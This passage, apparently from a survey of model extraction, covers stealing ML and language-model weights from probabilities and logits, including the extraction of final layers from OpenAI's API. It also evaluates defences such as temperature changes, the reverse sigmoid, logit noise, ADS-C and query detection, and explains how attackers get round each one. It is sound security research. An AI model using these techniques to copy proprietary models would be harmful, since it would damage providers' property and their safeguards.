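Probabilities can also expose some of a transformer's weights. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, considered text classifiers built on a public encoder, the part of the network that turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the embedding is y, the final layer computes the logit of class i as aᵢ·y + bᵢ. Subtracting the log-probability of the first class gives

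ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·y + (bᵢ − b₁)

Softmax's unknown constant cancels out. If the company left the public encoder unchanged, the attacker can calculate the embedding y for any passage, so the only unknowns are the differences between the final layer's weights. The attack is then the same as the one on softmax regression, with y in place of the raw input.

BERT-base has embeddings of 768 numbers, and 769 queries were enough to copy, with 100% agreement, a sentiment classifier that used the unchanged encoder. However, that classifier was only 75% accurate, compared with 91% for one whose encoder the researchers had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings, so the attacker's equations are no longer exact. Agreement fell to 83% on sentiment and to 44% on sentence relations, where random guessing would give about 33%.

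Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a surrogate first and using its encoder to solve for the final layer. With enough queries, this was usually more accurate than training alone, but the median gain across 18 tests was only about 0.3 percentage points.

A generative model's final layer is easier to expose because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the layer computes the logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites the LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. A toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b), could have the logits a, b, a + b and a − b.

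| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 7, −1 |

The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, and any other row would be some combination of them. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore tell that the hidden state has two numbers. In a real model, the attacker collects logit vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped at 2,048 dimensions, the true size of its hidden state. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature would not change the number of dimensions.

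The same vectors determine the final layer only up to a change of coordinates. If W is the layer's weight matrix and h is the hidden state, the logits are Wh. Replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h gives the same logits for any invertible matrix G.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. The services returned log-probabilities for only a few tokens, but they also let customers adjust token scores, and the researchers used these two features together to recover the full vectors. The attack recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. It also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the researchers not to publish. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the size at about 4,096.

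OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the final layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer alone. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that numerical effects inside a service can also reveal more than its interface officially provides.

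### Learning a whole model from its logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern across longer passages. They studied a table of a model's logits, with a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible pair of continuation and next token. The full table is too large to compute, so they calculated parts of it for several open models. In each case, combinations of a limited number of rows approximated all the others quite well. The number of independent rows needed is the table's rank. An untrained model didn't show the same pattern, so the pattern seems to develop during training.

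The logits for one prompt can therefore be approximated by combining the logits for unrelated prompts, even scrambled ones. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate continuations that reflected the target prompt. To find the right combination, however, they first had to query the model on the target prompt followed by other text.

If the rank is exactly d, the model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network with a hidden state of d numbers. At each step, the network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token, then applies another matrix and softmax to predict the next token. Golowich and colleagues prove that an attacker who can request full logits for any text could learn such a network efficiently. The number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the required precision.

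The proof doesn't extend to sampled text. Even a model of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, the problem of finding which hidden set of bits determines whether an answer is odd or even when some answers are wrong. Researchers believe no efficient method can solve it from samples. This is consistent with the success of generated answers on GSM8K, because noisy parity is a deliberately difficult case. The GSM8K surrogate also started from the victim's own base model and had worked solutions to imitate.

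Real language models have only approximately low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extend the guarantee to approximate cases, but their theorem needs an approximation error of about 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. In the one-billion-parameter model they measured, the error fell much more slowly, roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

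They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The resulting rank-4,000 model produced readable but slightly confused sentences. To attack a commercial model, an attacker would also need logits for the whole vocabulary, which most services don't return.

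## Can a provider protect a model by changing the temperature of its outputs?

Changing the temperature of a model's outputs gives it very little protection. The predicted class stays the same, and an attacker who receives precise probabilities can reverse the change. Softer outputs have made some surrogates worse and others better, but the attackers in those experiments seem to have trained on the probabilities without first reversing the change. Other defences distort the probabilities in ways that are harder to reverse. They can ruin a surrogate trained on the probabilities, but they also mislead honest customers who rely on those probabilities, and the attacker can usually train on the labels instead.

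### The case for and against

Changing the temperature is an appealing defence because it requires no retraining, and customers who read only the label notice no difference. Either a lower or a higher temperature looks as if it could hinder extraction. Lowering it pushes each answer towards a hard label, so at T = 0.5 the car photograph returns 0.9997, 0.0003 and 0.0000001. Raising it pushes each answer towards equal probabilities, which might make it harder to train a surrogate.

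An attacker can reverse the provider's temperature change with the same rescaling used to soften probabilities. At a served temperature of 4, the model returns 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the car photograph. The attacker raises each number to the fourth power, rescales them to sum to 1, and gets back 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. If the provider keeps T secret, the attacker can try several powers and keep the one that trains the best surrogate.

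Very low temperatures destroy information because computers store numbers with limited precision. Serving at T = 0.1 turns a margin of 14.4, typical of a confident CIFAR-10 classifier, into 144. The runner-up's probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁶³, too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the service returns zero. High temperatures don't have this effect, and even at T = 1,000 an attacker can recover the differences between logits to within about 0.0001 from 32-bit probabilities. If the provider also rounds to a few decimals, a moderately high temperature can reveal more than T = 1, as calculated earlier for rounded outputs. A provider who wants to hide the lower classes can return only the label instead of changing the temperature.

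Changing the temperature can also harm honest customers who need calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a clinic sends every scan classified with less than 90% confidence to a specialist. If the provider starts serving at T = 4, a typical confidence might fall from 98% to 67%, and the specialist would have to read nearly every scan. The provider could tell the clinic which temperature it used so that the clinic could correct for it, but an attacker with an ordinary account would learn it too. A slightly raised temperature can improve calibration, because well-trained networks tend to be overconfident, but this benefit doesn't depend on whether anyone is copying the model.

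### Softened text classifiers

He et al. tested the effect of changing the output temperature of four BERT classifiers, two that classify reviews by sentiment and two that classify text by topic. The attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy, with the victims' accuracy in the first row.

| Output | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News | Blog posts |
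|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary probabilities | 85.3% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| T = 5 | 85.3% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| T = 0.5 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Hard labels | 84.6% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 85.6% |

Softening to T = 5 raised the attacker's accuracy by only 0.4 points on Yelp (four of 1,000 reviews) and AG News (six of 1,457 test articles). It made no difference on Trustpilot and lowered accuracy on the blog posts. Hard labels lowered accuracy on all four tasks, but only by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

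The effect on adversarial examples was larger. At T = 5, examples made with the surrogate fooled the victim more often on every task. Their success rate rose from 48.6% to 58.7% on Trustpilot and from 47.5% to 53.3% on AG News. Hard labels lowered the rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. Softening therefore looks like a poor choice for a provider worried about attackers using a surrogate to prepare adversarial examples.

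In a companion paper, *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) used a smaller version of AG News and averaged five runs. Surrogate accuracy rose from 71.95% to 72.48% at T = 5, which they cite as a case where softening helped the attacker. But it also rose to 72.32% at T = 0.5, so the gain may have little to do with softness. The fall to 69.11% with hard labels is more convincing. Their blog results match those of He and colleagues to the first decimal, so these results don't count as separate evidence.

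Chen and colleagues also used the surrogates to infer private details from text like the victim's training data, such as an author's age or which people an article named. For names in AG News, the attack's F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms, rose from 84% to 89% when the provider served outputs at T = 5. With hard labels, it fell to 78%. Softening the outputs also made the attack more successful on the other two datasets.

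Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, tested changing the temperature as a defence for a classifier of clothing images. They measured how often the served probabilities and those of the attacker's surrogate were close to the true ones. The surrogate's were close more often in almost every case, so the defence reduced accuracy more for customers than for the attacker. They note that they had optimised the queries for the attacker, so the result is weak evidence about a less prepared one.

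### Softened image classifiers

Ullah and Khojasteh report the largest effects. They served three image classifiers at different temperatures with no other defence. The table shows the change in the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with serving at T = 1.

| Victim | Surrogate's accuracy at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 10 | T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | +0.9 | +4.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
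| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | Not reported | +1.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | Not reported | −1.0 | −5.2 | −6.5 |

Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the pattern to how much information each victim's lower probabilities contain, since the surrogate gained most where the victim gave the most probability to non-target classes. If they are right, softening exposes useful relations between classes where they exist and otherwise just dilutes the label. To rule out the amount of softening as the cause, they compared CIFAR-100 at T = 4 with CIFAR-10 at T = 10. The median top probability was 0.42 in both cases, yet one surrogate gained 4.7 points and the other lost 5.2.

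That comparison is uneven because the number of classes differs. A top probability of 0.42 is about 6.5 times the average probability of a wrong class when there are ten classes, and about 72 times when there are 100. The CIFAR-10 surrogate therefore learned from outputs in which the right class stood out much less.

More importantly, the attacker didn't rescale the served probabilities. The surrogate trained on them at T = 1, so when the provider served CIFAR-10 at T = 12, the surrogate learned to reproduce a typical margin of 1.2 instead of 14.4. An attacker who first raised the probabilities to the twelfth power would have recovered the T = 1 answers and obtained the 81.4% surrogate, avoiding the 6.5-point loss.

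The gain on CIFAR-100 didn't depend on the provider changing the temperature either. An attacker can take the fourth roots of an ordinary service's probabilities, renormalize them, and train on exactly the same targets. If the outputs are unrounded, the provider's choice of temperature doesn't affect which surrogates an attacker can train. The experiment shows which targets suit a surrogate whose own temperature stays at 1, which is useful to an attacker but is little help in judging defences.

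The explanation may still be partly right. Frank and Davis found that high training temperatures help only when the victim's low probabilities contain real information, and CIFAR-100 has more classes to relate to each other. But Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogate did well at T = 100, which would be surprising if a CIFAR-10 classifier had nothing useful in its lower logits. They used a different victim and apparently softened the outputs of both models. Ullah and Khojasteh softened only the victim's outputs and trained for 50 passes through the data at every temperature, so their CIFAR-10 surrogates may have learned poorly because the training signal was weak. Training surrogates of the same three victims with matched temperatures would help settle the question.

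### The reverse sigmoid

Temperature is easy to undo because each set of served probabilities comes from only one set of original probabilities. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, designed a transformation without this property, called the reverse sigmoid. It replaces each probability y with

ŷ = α[y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)]

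Here s is the sigmoid function, s(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and s⁻¹(y) is the log-odds of y. The provider chooses β and γ, and α rescales the results to sum to 1. The subtracted term is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below, so the formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, with the largest increases for the lowest.

With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2, the car photograph's probabilities become 0.69 for "car", 0.12 for "truck" and 0.19 for "carrot". The label is still right, but the answer now suggests that a car looks more like a carrot than like a truck, a reversal that no change of temperature could produce.

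The formula can also map two different probabilities to the same value. For example, original probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.18 both become 0.233 before the final rescaling. An attacker who knows the formula therefore has two possible original probabilities for many of the classes, and up to 2ᴷ combinations for an answer with K classes.

Lee and colleagues tried several replies to the defence on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the victim.

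| Attacker's method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Putting the same formula in the surrogate | 10% |
| Training on squared error | 18% |
| Learning to invert the formula from 16,670 true pairs | 22% |
| Keeping only the labels | 78% |

Keeping only the labels worked far better than any attempt to use the defended probabilities. It took 19,200 queries to reach the agreement that an attacker with undefended probabilities reached with 4,800, so the defence raised the number of queries by a factor of 4. On MNIST the factor was about 64, since 19,200 labelled images did slightly worse than 300 with undefended probabilities. Both factors depend on how much more the undefended probabilities help an attacker than labels alone, and in some later experiments with larger classifiers they did not help.

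Attackers may also do better than the inversion result suggests. According to Ullah and Khojasteh, later attacks such as D-DAE learn to undo fixed transformations of this kind.

Honest customers get badly distorted probabilities. The KL divergence between the original and served answers averaged 1.26 on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST. The formula left the top class unchanged on at least 99% of inputs for five of the six datasets, but on only 85% for CIFAR-10, where the victim model's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

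### Adding noise to the logits

*Caliber* describes a defence that adds Gaussian noise to each logit before softmax, with the same standard deviation σ for every class. If σ is 2 for the car photograph, the difference between the noise on two logits has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so there is an 8% chance that "truck" overtakes "car" and the same chance that "carrot" overtakes "truck".

Logit scales differ between models, so the provider sets the noise level σ relative to the victim's median margin S, using the ratio v = σ²/S². It then fits a curve showing how accuracy falls as v rises and uses the curve to find the noise level for a target accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, the resulting accuracy missed the target by an average of 1.1%.

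An attacker can't remove the noise by changing the training temperature, because dividing a noisy logit z + ε by T gives z/T + ε/T, which leaves the noise as large relative to the signal as before. The attacker can instead send the same input M times and average the answers, which divides the noise variance by M. *Caliber* includes a proof that no other method does better in the worst case. Reducing the variance from v to a tolerable level u therefore takes at least v/u queries for that input.

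This bound covers the logits of one input and doesn't limit extraction as a whole. A surrogate learns from thousands of different inputs, and errors that point in random directions partly cancel out during training. In the main experiment, the provider added enough noise to lower a CIFAR-100 victim's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three surrogates that would otherwise have reached about 60% fell to between 49.3% and 51.5%, so all of them were more accurate than the answers they had learned from. In a separate run, the attacker averaged repeated queries:

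| Queries per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% | 60.5% |

Sixteen queries per image cancelled the defence almost completely. For the attacker's 25,000 images, this would have raised the bill from $12.50 to $200 at Google's old minimum price. The provider can stop exact repeats from cancelling the noise by always adding the same noise to the same input. With that change, 16 queries per image left the surrogate at 50.3%. The attacker would then have to send slightly altered copies of each image, because each altered copy gets new noise.

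The same cancelling effect appeared when He and colleagues added noise to probabilities. Their heaviest noise cut the Trustpilot victim's accuracy from 85.5% to 63.2%, but the surrogate still reached 82.7%. For models with two classes, Xian and colleagues prove that if the provider flips each label at random, with a probability below one half for every input, an attacker who minimises the expected error recovers the original model exactly. The proof does not account for a limited query budget, but it shows why random errors are an inefficient defence.

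An attacker who uses only labels doesn't avoid this defence, because the noise changes some of the labels too. When the service returned only noisy labels, with victim accuracy at about 47%, a surrogate trained on one label per image reached 44.9%. Taking a majority vote over 64 queries raised that to 56.0%, still below the 60.5% possible with clean labels. The noise therefore reduces the accuracy of a label-only attacker's surrogate, which the reverse sigmoid mostly doesn't, but only because it gives customers wrong answers.

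*Caliber* limits the harm to customers by adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious. An honest customer flagged by mistake gets fewer correct labels, and one who uses the full probabilities is affected even at mild settings. The effect is greatest on inputs that are already difficult for the victim model. In the noisy CIFAR-100 service, the noise changed the label for 42.6% of all images and for 72.8% of the 20% of images with the smallest margins.

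### Changing only the lower classes

Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, ADS-C, keeps every label and changes the other probabilities in the direction that should hurt a surrogate most. The provider first trains a small network, the proxy, to stand in for the attacker's surrogate. It then makes two copies of the proxy and adjusts their weights slightly, so that one agrees less with the victim on held-out data and the other agrees more. For each query, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every class:

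Δᵢ = (ln pᵢ from the worse copy − ln pᵢ from the better copy) / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the adjustment. If Δᵢ is positive, a surrogate that learns to give class i more probability should move towards the worse copy. The provider adds λΔᵢ to the victim's logit for class i, where λ sets the strength of the defence.

Without a limit on λ, this harms the victim more than the surrogate. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 0.5, the victim lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the surrogate 5.9, because the change often made a wrong class the top prediction. ADS-C therefore calculates a separate limit on λ for each input. If t is the top class, class j overtakes it when λ(Δⱼ − Δₜ) exceeds the gap between their logits. The provider keeps λ just below that point, leaving a gap of at least 0.05 unless the original gap was already smaller.

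Suppose the values of Δ for the car photograph are 0 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 10 for "carrot", and the provider wants to use λ = 3. "Carrot" would overtake "car" at λ = 0.8, so the provider uses 0.795 instead. The logits become 8, 4.795 and 7.95, and the customer receives probabilities of 0.50 for "car", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.48 for "carrot". The customer still gets the correct label but can't use the probabilities to judge how confident the model is.

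At λ = 3, surrogates trained on the defended probabilities lost between 13.3 and 29.6 points, while the victims' accuracy didn't change.

| Victim | Surrogate with ordinary probabilities | Surrogate with defended probabilities | Surrogate with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.84% | 34.51% | Not reported |

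The last column shows the attacker's best response, which is to discard the probabilities and train on labels. This attacker does as well as before the defence, because ordinary probabilities were no more useful than labels to a surrogate trained at T = 1. The defence looks more useful against an attacker who would otherwise rescale the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, training on probabilities softened to T = 4 would have given that attacker about 52%, roughly five points more than labels give. On CIFAR-10, rescaling gave no such gain, at least with the surrogate's own temperature fixed at 1.

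The provider has to return wrong labels to hurt an attacker who uses only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried ignoring the limit for a random tenth of inputs. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the victim's accuracy by 6.4 points and the label-only surrogate's by 8.5. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 7.9 and about 8.5 points. Few providers would want to make their product that much less accurate for so small an advantage.

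Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker against ADS-C, because the same input always gets the same answer. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, since it rescales the added term together with the original logits. An attacker could try to estimate the added term and subtract it, perhaps by training their own victim models and applying the same defense to them. Ullah and Khojasteh didn't test this and leave a formal analysis to future work, but they argue that the attacker would have to reconstruct a direction that depends on the provider's hidden proxy.

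Customers who need calibrated probabilities no longer get them. At the recommended setting on CIFAR-100, the average KL divergence between the original and served probabilities was 0.8 to 0.9. Ullah and Khojasteh consider this acceptable because most customers read only the label. But a provider with such customers could return only the label, which would give the attacker no more information than ADS-C does. The defence makes most sense for a provider that must keep returning scores or hopes attackers won't notice the distortion.

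They also combined the version without a limit with a higher served temperature. Dividing the logits by T shrinks every gap between them but leaves the added term unchanged, so another class overtakes the top one at a λ that is T times smaller. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 0.2, serving at T = 4 raised the damage to the surrogate from 1.1 points to 17.8, but the victim lost 25.1 points. A gentler version kept the limit and softened only overconfident answers. For the same amount of distortion, it did less damage to surrogates than ADS-C alone, except at mild settings.

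### Networks that answer at every step

Lee and colleagues also used the reverse sigmoid to defend a recurrent classifier of film reviews, and it lowered the surrogate's agreement from 84% to 60%. This is some evidence that distorting probabilities works on recurrent networks too. Nobody has published a test of any of these defences on a victim that gives an output at every step, like the LSTM that Takemura and colleagues attacked in 2020.

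An LSTM victim that returns probabilities at every step would be harder to defend with noise. Its logits may barely change between the last two steps, so if the service draws new noise at each step, the attacker can average several noisy readings of almost the same logits from a single query. ADS-C wouldn't have this weakness, because its changes aren't random, but the provider would need a recurrent proxy and have to apply the limit at every step.

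Keeping the top class unchanged would also leave the leaky time as easy to find as before. Because the attacker in Takemura and colleagues' study already had true labels, they could ignore the distorted probabilities and still train a reasonably good surrogate. If customers don't need the intermediate answers, withholding them would be simpler than distorting them.

### Using temperature to spot unusual queries

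A provider can also use temperature to help decide which queries to answer honestly. Shafran and colleagues modified victim models to give false answers, supplied by a second module, whenever the confidence calculated at T = 2 fell below a threshold. The attacker never sees the probabilities at T = 2, so it cannot rescale them.

The higher temperature is needed because classifiers often assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. At T = 1, the CIFAR-10 victim assigned a confidence above 90% to 59% of random images. At T = 2, it did so for only 0.00001%. For a BERT classifier of sentence relations, the share of random text above the threshold fell from 45% to 0.01%.

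Raising the temperature makes a confidence threshold stricter. With two classes, a confidence of 90% requires a difference between the logits of 2.2 at T = 1 and 4.4 at T = 2, so the provider could get the same result at T = 1 by raising the threshold to 98.8%. With more classes, raising the temperature is no longer equivalent to raising the threshold, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the combined probability of all the unlikely classes.

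This defence makes the service less reliable for honest customers who send difficult or unusual inputs. The second module shuffles the classes to hide the real answer, so a customer whose blurred photograph falls below the threshold is likely to get a wrong label, with no sign that it is wrong. A lower threshold gives fewer of these customers wrong labels but lets more of the attacker's queries through.

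An attacker can still get real answers by sending inputs that resemble the victim's training data closely enough to pass the test. This is easier for some tasks than others. In Shafran and colleagues' language experiments, the defence was less effective against Wikipedia sentences, and even against meaningless strings of real words, because both were similar enough to the victim's usual inputs.
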